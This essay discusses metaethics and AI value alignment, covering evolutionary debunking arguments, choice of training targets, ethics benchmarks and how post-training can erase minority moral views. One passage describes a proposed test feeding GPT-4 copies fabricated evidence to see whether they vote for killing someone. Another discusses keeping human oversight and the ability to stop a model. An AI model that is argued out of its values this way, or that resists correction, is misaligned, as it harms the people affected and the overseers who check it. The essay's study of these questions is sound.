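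In one of several realist replies, David Enoch argues that a third factor could connect evolution with moral truth. If survival is generally good, and evolution led us to value what helps us survive, then many of our values will be roughly correct even though moral truths did not influence evolution. Street would object that "survival is good" is itself one of the judgments in question. That objection is fair if realists have to defend their values from scratch, but less persuasive if they only have to show that their values and evolutionary theory fit together. Much of the dispute is about which of these they have to do.

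Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, challenges the fourth step by arguing that the three main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that the argument proves too much. On this view, if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and few people are willing to say that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism avoids Street's dilemma because it doesn't need a tracking relation, but that it faces a different version of the dilemma.

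Street rejects realism rather than concluding that our values are mistaken. If value depends on our attitudes, we should expect our values to overlap with the evaluative truth, whatever caused those attitudes. People's judgments are then the starting point for moral truth, but a survey still won't show which judgments people would keep after reflection.

### Singer and Greene on unreliable intuitions

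Rawls thought that the causes of people's moral judgments were irrelevant to whether ethics is objective. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene think that some causes give us reason to distrust the intuitions they produce. In brain-imaging experiments from 2001, Greene and his colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered dilemmas like pushing the man off the bridge than when they considered ones like pulling the switch. Singer suggests that we recoil from the push because our ancestors could only hurt each other at close range. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has existed. Singer and Greene conclude that we should trust such reactions less and give more weight to the consequences of what we do.

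Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the neuroscience contributes almost nothing to this conclusion. The argument works only if physical closeness makes no moral difference. Brain scans don't show that, so we have to rely on moral intuition to judge it. He also argues that an evolutionary explanation can't discredit only one set of intuitions, because the intuition that we should save more lives has an evolutionary history too.

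Berker's first point seems right, and it limits what experiments can establish. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pushing a man into the boxcar's path averaged 5.3, dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever averaged 4.5, and diverting the boxcar with a switch averaged 3.7. These results suggest that physical contact affects people's verdicts but doesn't fully explain them, since using the trapdoor involves no contact and was still rated worse than using the switch. Whether contact should affect the verdict is a moral question. Someone who has answered it can use the experiment to identify judgments that are mistaken by the standard her answer sets.

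### Debunking arguments and value alignment

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Dale and Saad argue that anyone attempting it has to deal with debunking arguments, even if the arguments are unsound. An engineer who has good but misleading evidence that evolution distorted her values shouldn't simply build those values into a machine. An inconclusive argument can still reduce her confidence in one moral view compared with another.

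She also can't avoid the issue by aiming at what people want instead of what is right. People may want to consider the best evidence, which could include evidence about where their values came from. If she aims at what they would want with full information, that information includes the origins of their wants. Dale and Saad make a similar point about moral truth, using the example claim that wasting food is always wrong. If constructivism is right, and people who knew the claim's evolutionary history would reject it on reflection, then evidence for that history is evidence that the claim is false. The same could be true of the verdict on the promise, so basing morality on human responses doesn't make it immune to debunking.

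Dale and Saad then present a dilemma for systems that learn by imitating people. If the people a system imitates don't respond properly to debunking arguments, it won't learn to do so either. If engineers look for better examples, they will find that experts disagree about the right response, often state it vaguely, and have produced far too few examples to train a large model. The promise survey is an extreme case of the first problem, because it records a hundred verdicts but not how anyone would respond to an account of where those verdicts came from.

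They don't recommend training systems to accept every debunking argument. They think it is better for a system to change its values too little than too much, because responding badly to such an argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding well wouldn't fix a dangerous one. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. As a small test, they imagine three copies of GPT-4, one trained to argue as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give them fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against would stop the killing. The protection depends on the members not sharing the same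 mistake, and three copies of one model, trained on much the same human judgments, might well share it.

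## Which values to train on when the theory of morality is unsettled

Even the members of a parliament of AI systems need starting values, and developers have to choose them before philosophers agree on what morality is. For the model in the promise example, developers could choose from at least five training targets.

| Training target | What training rewards | Possible output about the promise |
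|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Matching the answer most people gave | "It is wrong" |
| Distribution of opinion, stated as a report | Stating accurately how people's answers divide | "70 of 100 readers judged it wrong" |
| Judgments corrected by reflection | Matching the answers people would give if they knew more and thought longer | Depends on what those answers would be |
| Written principles | Following principles that the developers wrote down | "It is wrong, because he gave his word and had no strong reason to break it" |
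| Values chosen by a fair procedure | Following values that the people affected chose in a way they could all accept | Depends on what they chose, perhaps an answer that gives both sides |

The targets can overlap. For instance, the people affected could vote on which principles to write down, and one of those principles could be to report how people's answers divide.

### Correcting judgments by reflection

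The third target is the hardest to collect data for, because surveys record what people think now. Its most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes these improved versions share.

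Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that we know what such a procedure would mean for most people. In *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft posted online, Dai argues that competition for status can push people's values to extremes. Dai's example is filial piety in China, which became so demanding that people admired those who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make broth for a sick parent. If a person's values can change this much in ordinary life, and they have no interest in examining them, it is unclear which values an AI should extrapolate.

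The Meaning Alignment Institute has tried a more modest method, moral graph elicitation, which asks people what they would do in a real situation and which value is wiser in which context. Its researchers asked a representative sample of 500 Americans questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. They report that the method helped Republicans and Democrats find values they could agree on. But calling one value wiser than another is itself a value judgment, so the method collects these judgments without testing whether they are right.

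Reflection also helps less if it leads to different places. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai lists six possibilities:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values.
2. There are such facts, but they only partly control what most intelligent beings do.
3. There are no such facts, but there is a right way to turn conflicting feelings and intuitions into consistent preferences.
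4. There is no right way, but each person's reflection eventually settles on one answer.
5. Reflection doesn't settle, and may depend on whether someone drank a cup of coffee first.
6. There are no facts even about what is rational.

Coherent extrapolated volition depends on wishes that people would share after reflection. Under the fourth possibility, each person's reflection settles but different people end up with different values, so there may be few shared wishes to act on, as one commenter points out. Under the fifth, even one person has no single extrapolated answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers, which is some reason to take the fifth possibility seriously, though their participants reflected for seconds or minutes, not years.

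### What four theories recommend

The best target depends partly on what makes moral claims true, if anything does.

| View | Target it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Judgments corrected by reflection | Reflection removes some mistakes, so the judgments that survive are better evidence of the moral facts |
| Response-based theories | Judgments corrected by reflection, or the majority verdict for a simple relativist | People's responses make acts wrong, and most of these theories count only responses under better conditions |
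| Expressivism | Written principles that the developers are willing to defend | Choosing values means taking a moral stand, and no independent moral fact can do that for the developers |
| Error theory | A report of opinion, with a fair procedure for deciding how the model should act | The report can be true, and people can find the procedure useful even if nothing is right or wrong |

These recommendations don't follow from the theories alone. A realist may think it wrong to impose even true values on people who reject them, and so prefer to choose values by a fair procedure. An expressivist who disapproves of judging in ignorance will want people to reflect. An error theorist who wants people to keep their promises might prefer a model that outputs "breaking a promise is wrong", although she thinks that sentence is false.

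A report of what people believe is the easiest claim to defend, because an accurate survey makes it true on all four views. But a model can't decide how to act from that report alone. A robot must either keep a promise or break it, even when people are divided. Supporters of all four views could also accept a fair procedure, for different reasons, though none of them would think its result true just because the procedure was fair. A majority verdict worded as a moral claim is the hardest to defend, since only a simple relativist thinks a majority's disapproval is enough to make it true.

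### A moral microscope or a weather forecast

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, contrast two kinds of machine. A realist can hope for one that works like a microscope and detects moral facts that people miss. If wrongness has effects in the world, as some naturalist realists think, a machine might detect effects that people aren't sensitive enough to notice. It might also avoid known distortions, such as people's tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. An antirealist thinks there is nothing for such a machine to detect, so she can only expect one that simulates people's moral judgments, which is more like a weather forecast.

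The microscope would be hard to test because its users could only compare its verdicts with their own considered judgments. If the two always matched, the users would learn nothing from it. If its verdict was that all hundred readers were wrong about the promise, the users would have to decide whether the verdict was correct or the microscope was broken.

Frank and Klincewicz suggest that engineers start from the least demanding combination of theories. They choose cognitivism because the symbolic programs of the time could handle sentence-like beliefs more easily than emotions. They choose externalism because it doesn't require the machine to be motivated by its own verdicts, and antirealism because engineers were far from able to build an instrument for detecting moral facts. The existing theory closest to this combination is fictionalism, a form of error theory according to which people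 should keep using moral language because it is useful.

They also report a reviewer's objection that a theory can be easy to build on and still be wrong about morality. Its convenience is not evidence that it is true and doesn't make up for any error.

The advice is better as a suggestion about what to build first, and even then it doesn't need antirealism. Frank and Klincewicz say that simulating human judgment is compatible with every metaethical position. A developer can predict people's moral judgments without denying that there are moral facts, as long as she doesn't claim that her model has found them.

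### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

Developers usually use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. Scoring requires correct answers, so anyone who claims to score a model's ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If there are no moral facts, the score measures something else, such as agreement with the people who supplied the answers.

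LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players choose, for example, between passengers and pedestrians, or between people crossing legally and jaywalkers. A carmaker could train its cars on the answers, score well against them and advertise its cars as more ethical than a competitor's. But the score would only measure how well the cars' choices match what players said they wanted. LaCroix and Luccioni add that moral dilemmas are a bad source of correct answers because philosophers design them not to have any.

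One might object that a vision model can learn to tell unicorns from horses even though unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that pictures of unicorns exist, and that people largely agree about what counts as one. If there are no moral facts, a developer can still have accurate data about social conventions, but she would be wrong to call a score against those data a measure of ethics.

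Their second argument applies even if moral realism is true. An AI system may face an unlimited variety of situations, and no dataset can include them all, which is known as the long-tail problem. This is more serious for a self-driving car or a healthcare robot than for a chess program, because a mistake in an unfamiliar situation can hurt someone.

The second argument proves less than they claim. A driving test covers very few of the situations a driver will meet, but it still gives some information about who can drive. The first argument doesn't account for response-based theories, on which moral claims can be true even if they depend on people. For a simple relativist, a good survey would even be the right benchmark.

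LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a high score on a test doesn't show that a model is ethical, but a low score on easy cases can still be a good reason not to use the model. For example, Delphi output "okay" for genocide that creates jobs, and most people don't need a theory of moral truth to count that against it.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics. They consider values "unambiguously relative", so developers who use the word have to state whose values they mean. That question is useful, and it has a clear answer for a model of the promise survey. But changing the word doesn't avoid metaethics, because the first two possibilities on Dai's list include facts about what everyone should value. It also doesn't tell developers which values to choose. LaCroix and Luccioni credit Iason Gabriel with separating this normative part of value alignment from the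 technical part of building the chosen values into a system.

### Fair procedures

One approach to the normative part is to look for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair rules for AI, rather than for the true moral theory. Rawls thought that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. If he was right, even a developer who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, and building it into a powerful system would impose it on those who disagreed.

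Developers could look for such principles among those that people already accept for different reasons, and human rights are the usual candidate. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Or they could let people vote on the principles.

These procedures don't help much in deciding whether the promise should be kept. No familiar human right entitles a dead man to have his friend keep a secret promise. People behind the veil might want promises to the dying kept, since any of them could be dying, but any of them could also be the person bound by a ruinous promise. A vote among the hundred readers would repeat the majority verdict, although the thirty might accept it more easily after agreeing to the vote. A fair procedure is better suited to deciding how a model should respond when people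 disagree, for example by giving the reasons on both sides.

The main objection is that "fair" is a moral word too. An error theorist thinks that no procedure is fair, and a realist can point out that even a fair trial may convict an innocent person. People also disagree about which procedure is fair. Rawls's method gives priority to the worst off, and a participant in the discussion of Dai's draft asks why it shouldn't maximise the average instead. Defenders can rightly reply that people need to agree on much less than the whole of morality, but somebody still has to decide who takes part.

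### Written principles

In 2021, Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson proposed combining ethical reasoning with observation, partly to avoid deriving "ought" from "is". Designers first justify their principles by reasoning, not by asking what most people think. One principle is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Whether a plan meets this principle is a factual question, which designers then answer by observation.

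Suppose the man broke his promise because keeping it was inconvenient and nobody would find out. If everyone in his position broke such promises, he probably couldn't have comforted his friend with one, because dying people would stop believing them. That is a factual prediction based on observation, but we need the principle to conclude that he ought to have kept his promise.

This method shows where the moral premise enters, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. The result also depends on how the designers describe the man's reasons. If he broke the promise because keeping it would have ruined his sister, dying people might still trust promises that allowed such exceptions. The designers can't determine from a survey which description to use.

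Some companies already write down the principles they want a model to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Anthropic published the current version of its document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. By good values, Anthropic means genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's 'Constitution' with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes the company as saying it is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in Claude knowing how to be ethical in a specific context.

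*Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, by rickmossart, quotes another passage, in which Anthropic tells Claude that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving." The phrase "moral knowledge" doesn't by itself commit Anthropic to a theory of morality. It sounds cognitivist, since only what is true can be known, but a quasi-realist who calls moral judgments true can also speak of moral knowledge.

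Anthropic asks Claude to put broad safety above being ethical in the broader sense, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Broad safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic explains that training is far from perfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to be able to correct.

All four theories give developers some reason to keep the ability to stop the model. A realist worries that the model has the moral facts wrong, and a response-based theorist worries that it has misread people's responses. An expressivist may come to disapprove of what the model does, and an error theorist may simply want it to stop. However, mistaken overseers can also stop a model that is right.

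### Wei Dai's warning

In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai describes an internship in a company's cryptography department. A colleague from another department had invented his own random-number generator and refused to replace it with a standard one. Dai had no experience attacking such systems but quickly found a way to predict its output. Cryptographers learn from experiences like this not to trust their own inventions, and Dai wants people who work on AI alignment to be just as wary of their own metaethics. Dai objects to building highly consequential systems that depend on a new theory before others have reviewed and accepted it, not to developing new theories.

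Dai gives two examples of how this could go wrong. If moral realism is true, an AI should find and follow the moral truth rather than be aligned with human values, but an AI designed to do that could be disastrous if there is no moral truth to find. In the second example, a developer who assumes non-cognitivism may conclude that people can't be wrong about their values and don't need help thinking about them. If they can be wrong, her system leaves their mistakes in place. This example is too simple, since quasi-realists are non-cognitivists who say that people do make moral mistakes, but the warning still applies to anyone who holds the cruder view.

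Dai admits that the comparison with cryptography has a weakness, because a programmer who distrusts her own code can use a well-tested algorithm, but metaethics has no theory that everyone accepts. Dai first suggests designing systems that don't depend on a disputed theory. Where that may be impossible, Dai says developers should explain, for each position people find plausible, why the system would do at least acceptably if that position were true. Dai also suggests telling company leaders and officials when a design has hidden philosophical assumptions, and supporting a pause in AI development.

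One reader replied that developers should avoid philosophy and rely on evolutionary moral psychology. That field might explain why people disapprove of breaking promises, but it wouldn't show whether they are right to disapprove. The reader also calls the proposal naturalism, which is one of the disputed theories.

A better reply, from a commenter on Dai's draft, is that morality is under-defined rather than unsolved. If so, there may be no solution for developers to wait for. But this doesn't make every choice equally good. Another commenter, who rejects moral realism, warns that people could still reflect badly with the help of their AI systems and reach outcomes that nobody would want for them. Dai's first suggestion can accommodate both comments, because developers can also check a design against the view that morality is under-defined.

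### 70% confident and 70% of people

A cautious developer might want the model to output "I am 70% confident that it is wrong" instead of only a verdict. That confidence is easy to confuse with the share of people who say it is wrong, but the two can differ. Suppose each of the hundred readers is only 60% confident that the man acted wrongly. If each gives the answer they think more likely, all hundred will say he acted wrongly, although nobody is very sure. In the actual survey, the seventy and the thirty might all be completely certain.

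How confident the survey should make someone depends on how reliable the readers are. Suppose she starts out undecided, the act is either wrong or not, and each reader independently has the same chance r of judging it correctly. The thirty answers of "not wrong" cancel out thirty of the seventy, leaving a surplus of forty. The odds that the act is wrong are then

(r/(1 − r))⁴⁰ to 1.

| Chance that each reader is right (r) | Resulting confidence that the act is wrong |
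|---|---|
| 0.450 | 0.0003 |
| 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.505 | 0.69 |
| 0.510 | 0.83 |
| 0.550 | 0.9997 |

The same survey can therefore justify almost any degree of confidence. It justifies about 70% confidence only if each reader is right about 50.5% of the time. The most extreme figures in the table are too extreme because readers aren't independent, and people who grew up with the same ideas tend to make the same mistakes. The main problem is still that nobody knows r. A model trained on all hundred answers may assign "wrong" a probability of 0.7, but this is a prediction of what similar respondents would say. Anyone who reads it as moral confidence is assuming something about how reliable the respondents are.

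The calculation also assumes that "it is wrong" can be true. Expressivists need some other account of being 70% confident that an act is wrong. This confidence can't be disapproval at 70% of full strength because, as Michael Smith points out, how confident someone is that an act is wrong can vary separately from how seriously wrong they think it is.

James Lenman and Michael Ridge each tried to solve this by combining an attitude with a belief. Roughly, a reader favours whatever an ideal adviser would approve of, and her moral confidence is her degree of belief about what the adviser would say. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued in 2009 that such hybrid views don't meet Smith's challenge. One difficulty is that the reader may doubt whether acts the adviser would condemn are wrong, and her belief about what the adviser would say doesn't capture that moral doubt.

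Another answer uses Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans. A reader could divide 100% among the pairs and give 70% to those whose plans include blaming the man. An expressivist would still have to say what state of mind the 70% represents. She can't call it a degree of belief that the act is wrong without using the notion she is trying to explain, and it isn't clear what it would mean to plan to blame someone to degree 0.7. An error theorist has less trouble, because if she is sure of her theory, her confidence that the act was wrong is zero, however many people condemn it.

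### How post-training can remove the minority view

A model can report disagreement only if it keeps information about the people who disagree. Post-training, the training on examples or feedback that follows pretraining, can weaken this information. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives a formula for training that perfectly balances high scores against the usual penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier outputs. Such training multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

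Suppose the model at first gives "it is wrong" a probability of 0.7, and its scores come from raters who also split 70 to 30. That answer then scores log(7/3) higher than the other, so training changes its odds from 7/3 to (7/3)^(1 + β).

| β | Probability of "it is wrong" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.9999 |

The raters' views are the same in every row.

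Dierking and colleagues tested what happens to a value when a model is trained towards its opposite. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such contrasts, they trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side. Copies trained on example answers soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. They did the same on questions about work and family, which the training had excluded.

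A narrow default might be acceptable if users could still ask for the opposing view, but with more training the models also became worse at giving that view when told to. Few of these failures were refusals. Mostly, the models could no longer recognise which answer expressed the opposing view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and left the default mostly unchanged.

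The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, and they warn that it isn't meant to represent deployed models, whose training combines many aims. The loss also came later when models answered in their own words. Even so, the results are a reason not to train a model to give the majority's verdict and assume it can still explain the minority's view on request.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear across a model's answers, and training raises the reward while keeping the answers close to those proportions. In their experiments, this improved the reward on one value contrast while moving the model's answers closer to the chosen proportions on another.

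For the promise, a developer could train the model to match the 70/30 split among readers. But if each answer gave only one side, about three in ten users would read "it is not wrong" without learning that most readers disagreed. The model would match the split across many answers without reporting it in any of them.

### The promise under three targets

Suppose the man himself asks the model whether he did wrong.

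Suppose a man asks the model whether something he did was wrong. If the developers trained it on the majority verdict of readers, and most readers called such acts wrong, it outputs "it is wrong." He may take this as a judgment on what he did, although the developers checked only what most readers said. If he asks how certain the answer is and the model gives the probability of its output, the figure may be close to 100% because the developers trained it only on the majority verdict.

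If developers train a model to report opinion, it answers a user who asks whether an act was wrong with "70 of 100 readers judged it wrong, and 30 did not." This is true whichever metaethical theory is right, but it doesn't answer his question, and he still has to decide whether to agree with the majority. The answer would help him more if the developers had also collected the readers' reasons, because he could then consider whether those reasons applied to him.

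To train the model on judgments corrected by reflection, the developers go back to the readers with more information. Suppose they explain that the friend had made the man promise to send some savings to an adviser, but the man later discovered that the adviser was a swindler and left the money for the friend's widow instead. After thinking it over, 30 of the 70 readers who had condemned him now excuse him, and 2 of the 30 who hadn't now do. That leaves 42 who judge the act wrong and 58 who don't, so the model outputs "it is not wrong."

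A realist can treat the new verdict as better evidence because the readers now know something relevant. Most response-based theorists will think it is closer to what would make the verdict true, though the readers still don't know everything. An expressivist may prefer it because she disapproves of condemning people in ignorance. An error theorist would have accepted "it is not wrong", read as a bare denial, before anyone reconsidered.

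The developers also had to decide what to tell the readers. They mentioned the swindler but not the colour of the envelope because they already thought that only the swindler mattered morally.
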